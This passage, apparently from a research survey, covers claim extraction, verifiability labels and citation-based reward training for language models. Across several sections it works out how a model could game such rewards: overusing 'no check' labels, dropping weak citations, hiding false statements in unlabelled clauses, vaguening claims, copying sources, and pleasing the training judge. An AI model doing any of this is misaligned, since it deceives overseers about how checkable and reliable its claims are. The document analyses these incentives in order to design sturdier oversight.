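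Claimify, a system from Microsoft Research described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), adds the option of extracting nothing from an ambiguous sentence. One example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Claimify extracts no claims from such a sentence if the surrounding text wouldn't lead most readers to the same interpretation. When it does extract a claim, it puts any context it had to infer in square brackets, so the overseer can see which words the model didn't write.

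Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and several competing systems on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They broke each sentence into pieces of information, marked each piece as checkable or not, and looked at which pieces each system captured.

| System | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable content captured (coverage) | Share of captured content that is checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
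| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% |

VeriScore extracts claims cautiously and misses 44% of the checkable content. SAFE extracts too much, taking at least one claim from more than 93% of the sentences that human annotators thought contained none. Claimify comes close to the better of the two on each measure. Its results look slightly better than they should because the coverage test left out sentences that Claimify had set aside as ambiguous. A language model did most of the grading, although the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage judgments in a sample of 80 sentences.

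They also tested whether lost context would mislead a fact-checker. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might come from a podcast about electric cars, but a search could easily turn up Smith opposing regulation in healthcare. They searched for evidence on each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. For about a fifth of the claims from every system, the verdict changed or the evidence for the extracted version didn't support the full one. Claimify did best, but only by about two percentage points.

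Human annotators found it hard to agree on what counts as checkable. Three people familiar with language processing labelled 6,490 sentences as containing a factual claim or not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 after discussing their disagreements. A model trained on such data to write no-check labels will reproduce some of this disagreement.

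### How finely to split

Metropolitansky and Larson decided not to score how finely a system splits text into claims, because there is no clear point at which to stop. "California and New York banned plastic bags" can be split into a claim about each state, and a system could go on to extract "California exists". Trivial claims like this also distort accuracy scores. If 8 of 10 claims are true, adding 10 trivial truths raises the accuracy from 80% to 90% without making the text more reliable.

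The best size for a piece of text depends on which model checks it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) gave several verifier models the same material in pieces of different sizes. A Llama 3 model with access to retrieved documents was most confident with one fact at a time, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking did best with four. Lu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small network to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it for increases in the verifier's confidence. On text from PerplexityAI, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average. On text from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy mostly didn't. In one setting, accuracy was 65%, compared with 84% for FActScore's way of splitting.

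Rewarding correct verdicts avoids this problem. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that combined the verifier's accuracy, a judge model's checklist and correct formatting. The model produced about 8 claims on average, compared with 23 for FActScore and fewer than 2 for Lu and colleagues' method. It scored 71.8% on verification, about six points higher than both. An untrained model prompted with VeriScore's instructions also produced about 8 claims and scored within two points of the trained model, so much of the gain may come from splitting text into claims of a sensible size.

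Splitting can also lose the claim that matters most. Song and colleagues mention the claim that winning a 1968 championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether one strengthened the other. Similarly, "fares fell" and "trips rose" can both pass a check even if the fare cut had no effect. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) requires the parts together to be equivalent to the original claim, which would prevent this. "Fares fell and trips rose" is weaker than "the fare cut caused the rise", so the causal claim has to stay whole.

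Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, give some direct support for attaching a check to each claim. They split 399 complex claims from tweets about breaking news into 1,169 smaller ones. Splitting clearly helped a model judge the original claims when each part came with its own evidence, but it didn't help and often hurt when every part came with the same bundle of articles. A check label that names a source for one particular claim supplies the kind of evidence that helped. However, annotators picked out that evidence by hand, so a model would have to point to the right passage about as well as they did. Akhter and colleagues also found that marking a part as "unverified" damaged the final verdict less than guessing wrongly, which is a reason to let models decline to judge a claim.

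### Why coverage matters

*Pitwall* (Santillana, 2026), which describes a system that writes live briefings on Formula 1 races, shows how a score can become meaningless when the extractor misses most of the claims. Santillana sorts claims into ten types, such as a driver's position or choice of tyre, and compares each one with timing data. The first extractor looked for fixed patterns of words. It worked on text from a template, but it found only 0 to 2 claims in freely written briefings that asserted 4 to 15 facts. The resulting scores were either 0.00 or a 1.00 based on a single claim. An extractor based on a language model found 8 to 15 claims per text and gave scores between 0.78 and 1.00.

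If a briefing asserts ten facts, three of them false, and the extractor finds only one at random, the briefing has a 70% chance of a perfect score and a 30% chance of zero, although its true score is 0.7. Gaps in vocabulary can also distort scores. Pitwall's list of tyres at first omitted three older types, such as the hypersoft, so the verifier marked true statements about them as false.

Santillana also used the verifier to choose training texts. A model-written text had to make at least one checkable claim and no contradicted ones. Of the final 3,045 texts, 81.9% were model-written texts that met this requirement, and the rest were template texts. Requiring a checkable claim excludes empty texts, but a briefing with one correct lap number and nine remarks that the data can't settle would still pass.

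Coverage matters even more when the model labels its own claims, because it could put a false statement in a subordinate clause and leave it unlabelled. An overseer who counts only labelled claims would not see the error, so the developer needs a separate extractor to look for unlabelled claims. Claimify's coverage suggests that such an extractor would miss about one checkable item in eight, even in text whose author wasn't trying to hide anything.

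### Five reasons for a missing check

A statement may lack a usable check because it is a value judgement, its wording is vague, the overseer can't get the data, the event hasn't happened yet, or the check would take too much time or money. These cases need different responses, but current methods don't separate them.

| Reason | Example | Usual treatment | A more useful label |
|---|---|---|---|
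| Value judgement | The fare cut was fair. | Unverifiable | No check: value judgement. Name the standard. |
| Vague wording | The buses are much busier now. | Unverifiable | Rewrite with a number and a date, then check. |
| Future event | Monthly trips will pass 50,000 by next March. | Often unverifiable | Read the counts up to and including March. |
| No access | The operator lost money on the cheaper routes. | Verifiable, then unsupported | Read the route accounts, which only the operator has. |
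| Excessive cost | Most of the new passengers used to drive. | Verifiable, then unsupported | Survey passengers; several weeks' work. |

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains models to write accurate long answers. It uses a judge model that answers yes or no to whether a claim is verifiable, so the first three reasons all lead to the same "no". The judge's instructions, taken from an earlier benchmark called FactBench, tell it to answer no if the claim contains an ambiguous reference such as "the war", relies on undefined evaluative words such as "attractive", or speculates about the future without stating a condition. The forecast of 50,000 trips would probably fail, although it names a number and a date. Yet the claim that the price of gold "could drop" if nobody wanted gold jewellery counts as verifiable under the same instructions, though hardly any observation could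 refute it.

Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines for annotators also put opinions, generic statements, speculation, interpretation and advice into one "unverifiable" group. Neither set of instructions identifies claims that are hard to check because of access or cost, since both tell the judge or annotator not to look for evidence. A claim about secret accounts, for example, counts as verifiable. When the search finds nothing, the claim is labelled unsupported, along with claims that are false.

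Strictly, only the value judgement should be labelled as having no check. Someone could check the other claims after rewriting them, obtaining the data, waiting or paying. Some overseers can do these things more easily than others. A regulator may be able to demand the operator's accounts, and a transport ministry may routinely run a survey that a newspaper reader could not afford.

Studies of fact and opinion suggest that a claim's phrasing is a poor guide to whether it can be checked. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims that fact-checking organisations had rated. They used language models to remove claims whose text contained too little to assess, then had GPT-3.5 mark each remaining claim as fact or opinion. It marked 60% as opinion, even though fact-checkers had rated all of them. Saju and colleagues checked 50 of these labels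 by hand and agreed with 48. So a model may be quite good at recognising opinionated language, but if it marks everything that sounds like opinion as having no check, it will exempt many claims that people do check. The five models that Saju and colleagues tested as fact-checkers also misjudged factual-sounding claims more often than opinions.

### What philosophers have said about value judgements

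In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. On the usual reading, he meant that purely factual premises cannot entail a moral conclusion. Someone can accept every figure in the bus report and still deny, without contradiction, that the fare cut was fair.

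A. J. Ayer went further in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) with his verification principle, which holds that a statement has factual meaning only if some possible observation would be relevant to whether it is true. Other statements are either true by definition or have no factual meaning. (Popper used refutability to separate science from other subjects, not meaningful statements from meaningless ones.) Ayer concluded that moral judgements express feelings. In his view, telling someone "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" adds disapproval to the statement that they stole it, but no further fact. If Ayer is right, a no-check label on a value judgement means that the judgement contains nothing that could be true or false.

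Few philosophers now accept the principle. One objection is that it fails its own test, since no observation seems relevant to it and it isn't obviously true by definition. Ayer later replied that he had meant it as a definition, but then others are free to choose a different one. Peter Geach raised a problem for the claim about feelings. Someone who says "if the fare cut was fair, the council should extend it" expresses no approval of the cut. Yet "fair" has to mean the same there as in "the fare cut was fair", or nobody could combine the two statements to conclude that the council should extend it.

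A more technical objection matters for check labels. Ayer first counted a statement as verifiable if it and some other premises together implied an observation that those premises didn't imply alone. Isaiah Berlin showed that nonsense can pass this test, and Ayer conceded the point with an example. "The Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together imply "this is white", which anyone can observe. A model could invent a check for a value judgement in the same way, by adding the premise "if the fare cut was fair, trips rose" and telling the overseer to look at the trip counts. The check is quick and gives a definite result, but it has no bearing on fairness.

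Hilary Putnam attacked the division between facts and values, most fully in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who calls a king cruel both describes how the king treated people and condemns it. Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty "thick", in contrast to thin ones such as "good". R. M. Hare had argued that anyone can separate the description, causing suffering, from the attitude towards it. Putnam and John McDowell replied that nobody can say exactly which acts the description covers without relying on the evaluation.

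Thick words, which describe as well as evaluate, are a problem for any system that deletes evaluative language. Claimify cuts "mind blowing" from a sentence about the "mind blowing speeds" at which a neutron star spins, which loses nothing because the sentence still gives the speed as up to 600 rotations per second. But if a report states that a ticket inspector was cruel to passengers, cutting "cruel" removes the accusation. A better label would direct the overseer to the complaint records to find out what the inspector did and to whom. Whether those acts amount to cruelty is partly a matter of judgement, but a reader who learns that the inspector only asked to see tickets can safely reject the word.

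Moral realists hold that some value judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards this view. Some realists, including Nicholas Sturgeon and Richard Boyd, argue that moral claims can be tested against evidence much as scientific theories are, with the help of background assumptions. But some of the assumptions needed to test a moral claim are themselves moral, so an overseer who rejects them has no reason to accept the test. A no-check label therefore shouldn't mean that a judgement is neither true nor false, but it can mean that no check would settle the matter between people who start from different standards.

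Even if a standard has no check, much of the argument for a value judgement does. The fairness claim could come apart like this.

| Part of the argument | Check label |
|---|---|
| The cut applied to the routes whose passengers have the lowest incomes. | Compare the list of routes with the operator's passenger survey. False if a poorer route kept its full fare. |
| No other fare went up to pay for it. | Compare the fare tables from before and after. False if any fare rose. |
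| A fare change is fair if it helps the poorest passengers most and nobody pays more. | No check: value judgement. |
| So the fare cut was fair. | Confirm that this follows from the three lines above. |

If the fare tables show an increase elsewhere, this argument fails, although the cut might still be fair by another standard. Ayer thought that moral disputes often rest on disagreements about facts, and when they do, this kind of split lets an overseer settle most of the dispute. But the model also chooses the standard, so it can justify a particular verdict by picking a standard that supports it. Someone who thinks passengers should pay the same price for the same distance could accept the first two rows and still call the cut unfair. The label should therefore include at least one serious rival standard and the verdict that follows from it.

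A model could also avoid the no-check label by attributing the judgement to someone else. "Many residents consider the cut fair" is a factual claim that a survey might well confirm. The survey wouldn't show that the cut is fair, but a hurried reader may not notice the difference.

### The incentive to overuse the no-check label

Suppose a developer trains a model to write check labels and gives it +1 for a claim that passes its check, −1 for one that fails and 0 for one labelled "no check". The average score for a claim with probability *p* of passing is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model scores higher by labelling such claims "no check".

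In the earlier example of a report with 40 claims, 8 were false, and a severe check passed 98% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the model labels every claim honestly, it scores 24.3 on average and the checks catch 7.2 of the false claims. If it can tell which 8 are false and marks them as having no check, it scores 30.7 and the checks catch none. The report also looks better, because the pass rate among claims with checks rises from 80% to 98%. Training therefore reinforces this mislabelling whenever the model can roughly tell its weaker claims from its stronger ones, even if it has no intention to deceive.

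More generally, if a pass scores *a*, a failure costs *b* and a no-check label scores *c*, the label pays whenever

*p* < (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*).

Raising the penalty for a failed check from 1 to 4 raises the threshold for presenting a claim as checkable from a 50% chance of passing to 80%. Heavy penalties that would deter a model from lying about checkable claims therefore also encourage it to label more claims uncheckable. Even a small reward for no-check labels has the same effect, and at least one published reward for citations gives credit to claims with no citation.

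One possible fix is to deduct half a point for each no-check label, which would lower the threshold to 25%. This would also penalize honest value judgements, so a model asked whether the cut was fair would learn to avoid the question or invent an irrelevant check.

Liu and Wang instead make the model leave out what a checker couldn't verify. Each correct claim earns 1 point, but 0.6 is subtracted for every claim, right or wrong, so a claim raises the expected score only if the model is more than 60% sure of it. If an answer's claims score too low on the verifiability test, the whole answer gets −1. This training and some earlier stages raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model's biographies from 46% to 66%. The method suits biographies, but it would prevent a model from offering any value judgement, even one it labelled correctly.

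A model can also avoid a check by wording a claim vaguely, as one of Liu and Wang's examples shows. Their instructions include a sample answer about Pech Merle, a French cave with prehistoric hand stencils, in which the stencils are given a 60% chance of being the oldest known and are therefore called "famous" instead. Whether they are the oldest can be checked, at least in principle, while "famous" is hard to refute. Developers should want a model to drop a doubtful claim, but replacing it with a vaguer one leaves the reader with much the same impression and nothing to check.

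Even without a training incentive, the type a system assigns to a claim can reduce the scrutiny that claim gets. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about financial documents by splitting them into typed claims. If the splitting fails, the system falls back on a single claim about causes. Its designers chose this type because it commits to no number or trend that evidence could contradict, but they warn that the fallback claim is also the most likely to skip the debate stage, in which other agents would challenge it.

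The most promising remedy is probably to audit the no-check labels. At the rates in the earlier sampling example, with one label in five audited and 80% of the faults found, a wrong no-check label has a 16% chance of detection. If leaving a claim out of the report scores 0 and the model gains nothing else by keeping it, any penalty makes leaving it out better than mislabelling it. But rewards for complete answers, like the one in SAFE, give the model something for keeping the claim. If each extra claim adds 0.3 to the score, the penalty has to exceed about 1.9 for leaving the claim out to be better.

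One good check is enough to show that a no-check label is wrong, so developers could reward a second model, the auditor, for finding one. This reward would also encourage the auditor to propose irrelevant checks, such as testing fairness by counting trips, and someone would have to reject these. Trained annotators often disagreed about what is checkable, so some honest labels would also be penalised. If the auditor wrongly claims to have found a check for one real value judgement in ten, and the penalty is 1.9, the model loses about 0.04 points on average per value judgement, which is probably tolerable. With a much larger penalty, the model would start to avoid value judgements altogether.

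The auditor's job would be easier if the model had to give a reason whenever it marked a claim as having no check. It would have to name who holds the data if the reason is lack of access, describe the check that would be too expensive if the reason is cost, give a date for a future event, and state the standard for a value judgement. If the model marks "the fare cut caused the rise" as a value judgement, it will have trouble stating a standard, and the auditor can see the mistake without having to think of the comparison between routes.

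## Training experiments in which the check is a cited source

A developer training a model to write check labels needs a way to score them. Citations are easier to score than most labels because a judge can compare the claim with the cited text. Developers have trained models to cite since at least 2021, and their experiments are good evidence on whether a model can learn to attach a check to each claim. The experiments include only claims that an existing document can settle, so they don't cover the 13% calculation or the forecast in the bus report.

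### From human ratings to automatic scores

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and quote passages, and then wrote an answer from its quotes. The quotes were meant to let raters judge an answer's accuracy without researching the subject themselves. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model ranked highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

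Raters could also record more detailed judgements, but training used only their overall verdict. It therefore did not reward WebGPT separately for good citations, and a fluent answer with weak references could score higher than a clumsy one with strong references.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, scored each answer's evidence separately from its plausibility. Their model, GopherCite, writes a claim, a document title and a quotation, which software forces to match the document word for word. Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model learned to predict both marks and the raters' preferences. Answers met both standards for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When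 the model skipped the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

GopherCite's raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, regardless of the quotation. The reward therefore depended partly on whether answers were true, unlike a reward from a judge that only compares one text with another. But Menick and colleagues found that the model could still pick misleading quotations from authoritative sources, and they suggested debate as a remedy. They did not try to ensure that the quotation was the model's real reason for its answer.

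Human ratings are slow and expensive. The ALCE benchmark, from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), was the first to score citations automatically. It computes two measures using a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages fully support them, and citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. If three of an answer's four sentences have full support and four of its five citations help, recall is 75% and precision is 80%. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two into an F1 score, using the same formula as SAFE. The F1 score in this example is 77%.

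ALCE's judge couldn't recognise partial support, so it rated precision lower than people did. ALCE's experiments covered only prompted models and involved no training. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) added training and used ALCE's measures to evaluate the results.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for "deep research", in which an agent runs several searches and then writes a long report with citations. They first released it in November 2025. Most of the model's reward comes from a judge model, which scores its answers against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question). A separate reward covers citations.

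1. Software splits the answer into claims and records which sources each claim cites.
2. It calculates *V*, the share of cited sources that match a passage the model actually retrieved. An invented reference lowers *V*, and an answer with no citations gets *V* = 0.
3. The judge model scores the support for each cited claim as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). For an uncited claim, it decides whether the claim needs a citation. The claim scores 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
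4. The judge scores precision as 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. Uncited claims automatically get 1.
5. Software combines the support and precision scores of each claim into an F1 score and takes the average, *F*.

The citation reward is 0.6*F* + 0.4*V*.

Suppose the bus report makes four claims, each with a genuine and relevant source. The operator's counts fully support the first claim, that trips rose, and a council notice fully supports the second, the date of the fare cut. The third claim, that the fare cut caused the rise, cites a newspaper article reporting only that trips rose after the cut, which the judge calls partial support. An old timetable fully supports the fourth claim, the number of routes. The support scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, and their mean is 0.875.

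The model could instead delete the third citation. If the judge decides that the claim doesn't need a citation, the claim's score rises from 0.5 to 1 and the mean rises to 1, even though readers can now check less of the report.

| | Citation kept | Citation dropped, judge accepts | Citation dropped, judge objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support scores | 1, 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Mean support | 0.875 | 1 | 0.75 |
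| Mean F1 (*F*) | 0.917 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Citation reward | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 |

Dropping the citation raises the expected reward if the judge is more than two-thirds likely to accept. If the source gives no support, the claim already scores 0, so dropping the citation cannot lower its score. An uncited claim here works like a no-check label, and the model has the same incentive to overuse it.

### Ways to score higher without citing better

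Whether the judge accepts an uncited claim depends on its instructions. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted DR Tulu's reward and published their judge's instructions, which require a citation for any sentence that introduces a number, a comparison or another concrete factual claim. Transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims that already have citations don't need one. If "Overall, the fare cut has clearly worked" followed three cited sentences, it could easily pass as a summary, even though it is the claim in the report that most needs a check.

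Under the same instructions, a claim counts as partially supported if the source backs more than half of it, even if the source contradicts the rest. A sentence that gives the right operator, month and route but the wrong number of trips could therefore earn a support score of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, although an overseer who opened the source would call it false.

DeepRubric also adds small bonuses for citing at least six different sources and for spreading them evenly through the text. The first bonus is worth at most 0.016 of the total reward, but it rewards the appearance of thorough sourcing. DeepRubric lowers the score for very short cited passages to stop the model from getting credit for citing fragments.

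Copying can also earn a high score, since a sentence taken word for word from a source is fully supported. Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of reward hacking that their rubrics can suppress. During training, a model compares several answers to the same question and writes new criteria, including penalties for bad habits found in those answers. In a test with a single question, this method reduced a different habit, answering a request for a survey paper with Python code.

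It isn't clear how far DR Tulu learned to drop weak citations. If it had done so often, citation recall should have fallen when another judge scored its reports, but recall rose by 20 percentage points over the course of reinforcement learning. The final model still gave about 36 citations per answer. These results don't rule out a few strategic omissions, which would hardly change an average but could matter a great deal if they affected the claims that support a report's conclusion.

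### How much better the citations became

Both projects started from Qwen3-8B, a small model. They first trained it on example research sessions written mostly by stronger models, and then used reinforcement learning. Their citation scores on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature were as follows.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
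| DR Tulu, after 16,000 examples | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepRubric, after 200 examples | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric, after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |

The benchmark and the rewards used different judge models, so these gains can't come only from learning one judge's quirks. They suggest that a small model can learn to attach relevant sources to most of its claims. DeepRubric's 200 examples from GPT-5.1 accounted for much of the improvement, so teaching a model to write check labels may not take much data. But recall remained just above 70%, which leaves many claims without adequate support.

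The citation reward may explain only part of the results. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 training steps because it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge made training much slower. They compared continuing to step 1,300 with the reward and without it. The run without it scored slightly higher on average across four benchmarks, at 61.2 against 60.6. On the scientific benchmark, where citation quality makes up half the score, the two runs were within 0.3 points of each other. The comparison began after the model had learned to cite, so it doesn't measure how much the reward helped at the start.

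Training for longer without the reward may have hurt citation performance. Shao and colleagues turned the reward back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. Zhu and colleagues give figures for two earlier versions of DR Tulu. Recall fell from 76.1% at step 1,000 to 73.7% at step 1,900, while the content of the answers improved. The drop is small and comes from one training run, but it would make sense for a developer to keep rewarding check labels throughout training.

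Zhu and colleagues trained DeepRubric on 8,864 questions, each with its own rubric. Their method first breaks a topic into small questions that retrieved documents can answer, then generates the main question and its rubric from the same material. The citation reward made up 20% of the total reward and the rubric reward 50%. DeepRubric averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, against 68.2 for the step-1,900 version of DR Tulu, with about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. In shorter runs, the average fell from 67.1 to 64.8 when a model wrote the rubrics from the question alone. Those runs all used the same mix of rewards, so they show that better rubrics help but not whether the citation reward does.

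When Shao and colleagues started reinforcement learning without first training the model on example sessions, it earned more reward than the main version but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suspect it may have learned to please the training judge.

### Evidence that has to fit together

The experiments described so far scored each claim separately. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that also tests whether the evidence forms a chain. They call it CaRR, for citation-aware rubric rewards, and use it on puzzle-like questions with short answers. An invented example is "Which football club plays in a stadium whose architect was born in Porto and also designed a concert hall in Oslo?" An agent could guess a club after checking only the stadium.

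CaRR splits the question into single conditions, such as "the architect was born in Porto", and counts a condition as satisfied only if it passes three tests.

- The answer names everyone and everything the condition refers to, here the architect.
- The cited web pages fully support the condition for that person or thing.
- Other supported conditions link it to the final answer.

The third test stops an agent from getting credit for a condition by citing facts unconnected to its answer. For example, an agent could name any architect born in Porto and cite a biography, but no source would show that this architect designed the club's stadium, so the condition would earn no credit. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, because an agent could otherwise cite everything it had opened.

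If *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *S* is the share of conditions satisfied, divided by the highest share among the attempts at that question, the reward is

0.7*A* + 0.3*A* × *S*.

A wrong answer therefore scores 0 however good its citations are. The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, first on 832 example sessions and then on 2,234 questions. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks, with the higher of two limits on how much text it could process.

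| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example sessions only | 30.3% |
| Plus reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Plus full CaRR reward | 36.6% |
| CaRR without the naming test | 34.3% |
| CaRR without the linking test | 31.9% |
| CaRR with citation credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the linking test, agents learned to satisfy conditions with people and things unrelated to the answer. When training rewarded only correct answers, the larger model cited fewer pages than before and satisfied fewer conditions, apparently because it had learned to stop at the first plausible answer. With CaRR, it searched longer and cited more.

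The last row of the table shows a risk of rewarding check labels. Early in training, correct answers were rare, so a wrong answer with good citations could score above its group's average, and training reinforced it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this because they knew the right answer to every question. A developer training a model to write reports usually doesn't know the right answers, and could end up rewarding well-labelled false claims.

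CaRR's task is also easier than writing check labels because the question's conditions are known in advance. The conditions are fairly severe checks, since a wrong club will probably fail at least one, but the agent doesn't have to think of them. In the bus report, the model would have to think of the comparison between routes itself.

### Finding the right source

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, removed the citation from each, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the missing paper with a scholarly search engine. The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper that the original author cited and 0 otherwise, with no judge model used in training. The model can select only papers that its searches return, so it can't invent one.

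Training on 350 passages raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from later papers. A baseline that submitted the first result of a simple fixed search scored 35.5%, while Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with no special training for the task, scored 72.0%. Training also raised accuracy on biomedical papers from 42.9% to 54.1%, though it included no biomedical papers.

Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model selected it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. This suggests that writing good search queries is the harder part of producing a check label that names a source. The researchers did not compare the model with one trained to imitate examples of successful searches, which might have worked as well.

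This reward is hard to game with persuasive wording, but it measures whether the model agrees with an author, not whether the paper supports the passage. Choi and colleagues treat checking for support as a separate task. If authors cite a famous paper out of habit, the model learns to do the same.

### Sources that could contradict the claim

A reward for check labels should give a model credit for finding sources that might contradict its claims. None of these four citation rewards was designed to do this.

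| System | What a source earns if it contradicts the claim |
|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0 for that claim, the same as a missing citation |
| DeepRubric | 0, or partial credit if it contradicts only a small part |
| CaRR | Nothing, because the condition counts as unsatisfied |
| AttriCite | 1 if the original author cited it, otherwise 0 |

Suppose a model has found a council press release that credits the fare cut with the rise in trips, and the operator's counts, which show that trips rose just as fast on routes with no cut. DR Tulu's reward gives the claim "the fare cut caused the rise" a score of 1 if the model cites the press release and 0 if it cites the counts. The model could also score 1 by writing that trips rose just as fast on the other routes and citing the counts. The citation reward is therefore the same for a one-sided report as for an honest one, and it gives the model no reason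 to look for the counts.

CaRR does reward refutation indirectly, because an agent that discovers its first candidate fails a condition, and then looks for another, is more likely to end up with the right answer. Rubrics can also help. DR Tulu's instructions for writing them give "conflates correlation with causation" as an example of a flaw to penalise, and the claim about the fare cut has this flaw. But a report loses points for it only if the model writing the rubric includes it.

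One of DR Tulu's published answers contains something close to a check label for a causal claim. Asked how a variant of the gene *CACNA1A*, which affects calcium channels in nerve cells, causes disease, the model wrote that the variant probably makes the channels harmfully overactive, but that its sources contained no direct measurements. It then listed experiments that would resolve the question, such as producing the channel in cultured cells and measuring the calcium current. It probably learned to do this from its example sessions, since GPT-5 was instructed to explain what further evidence would resolve a conflict or gap. The citation reward gives no credit for a proposed experiment, but the model still attached citations to its proposals, including one to a page that, according to its title, lists 90 variants reported for a related disease.

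Zhu and colleagues tested their rubrics by changing three to five facts, such as names, dates or negations, in each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of cases under their rubrics, compared with 86.8% under rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results. A developer might reward severity directly with a similar test, by altering a claim and checking whether the cited source contradicts the new version. For example, the operator's counts would contradict a claim of 64,556 trips, so they would pass as a check on the original figure of 46,556.

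This would work less well for claims about causes. The council would probably have credited its own fare cut for the rise whatever the real cause was. Its press release would still seem to be a severe check on the original claim, because it would contradict an altered claim that a new school had caused the rise. To notice this problem, the judge has to consider how the source came to be written, which none of these rewards requires.

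## Systems in which the check is a program or a proof

The citation rewards all depended on how a judge model or the original author read a text. Some claims, such as the 13% rise in the bus report, can instead be checked by a computer, which will get the same result every time. For these claims *r*, the time needed to run the check, drops to almost nothing. The overseer's remaining work is *v*, confirming that the program or proof tests what the English sentence states, and most of the problems with these systems arise in that step.

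### Letting an interpreter do the arithmetic

In 2022, language models could often plan the solution to a word problem but then got the arithmetic wrong. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model Codex write each solution as a short Python program, which an interpreter ran to produce the answer. Program of Thoughts, published the same month, works in much the same way.

On a standard set of grade-school maths problems, Codex solved 72.0% with PAL and 65.6% when it reasoned in words. The gap grew when the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex then solved 61.2% with PAL and 23.1% in words. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the worded reasoning was nearly the same for small and large numbers, so the errors were mainly in the arithmetic. Current models make far fewer arithmetic errors, but running a program still has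 the same limits.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has to work out how many loaves a bakery has left after it bakes 200, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold ones from a grocery store. Reasoning in words, the model added 93 and 39 to get 132, then calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the model should have added the returned loaves instead of subtracting them, which gives 200 − 132 + 6 = 74.

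If the model had added 93 and 39 and got 122, an interpreter would have corrected the sum. But a program containing the incorrect line `left = baked - sold - returned` runs without an error message and prints 62, although a reader can see the mistake in the code. PAL still got 28% of the original problems wrong, and since Python does sums like these correctly, nearly all of those errors must have been in the programs.

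*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to look for such errors automatically. It treats a model's reasoning as a program, runs that program on an altered version of the question, and compares the result with the model's fresh answer to the altered question. The two matched for 54.5% of correct pieces of reasoning and 16.4% of wrong ones, so a match roughly triples the odds that the reasoning is right. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is wrong, because the model answered only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly. The method therefore promotes answers when the results match but never demotes them for a mismatch. It also can't catch a consistent misreading, since a model that always subtracts returned loaves will make the same mistake in both results.

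### Numbers tied to data records

A model can retrieve the right number and still print a different one. Solatorio (2025) proposes a remedy, developed at the World Bank, in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*.

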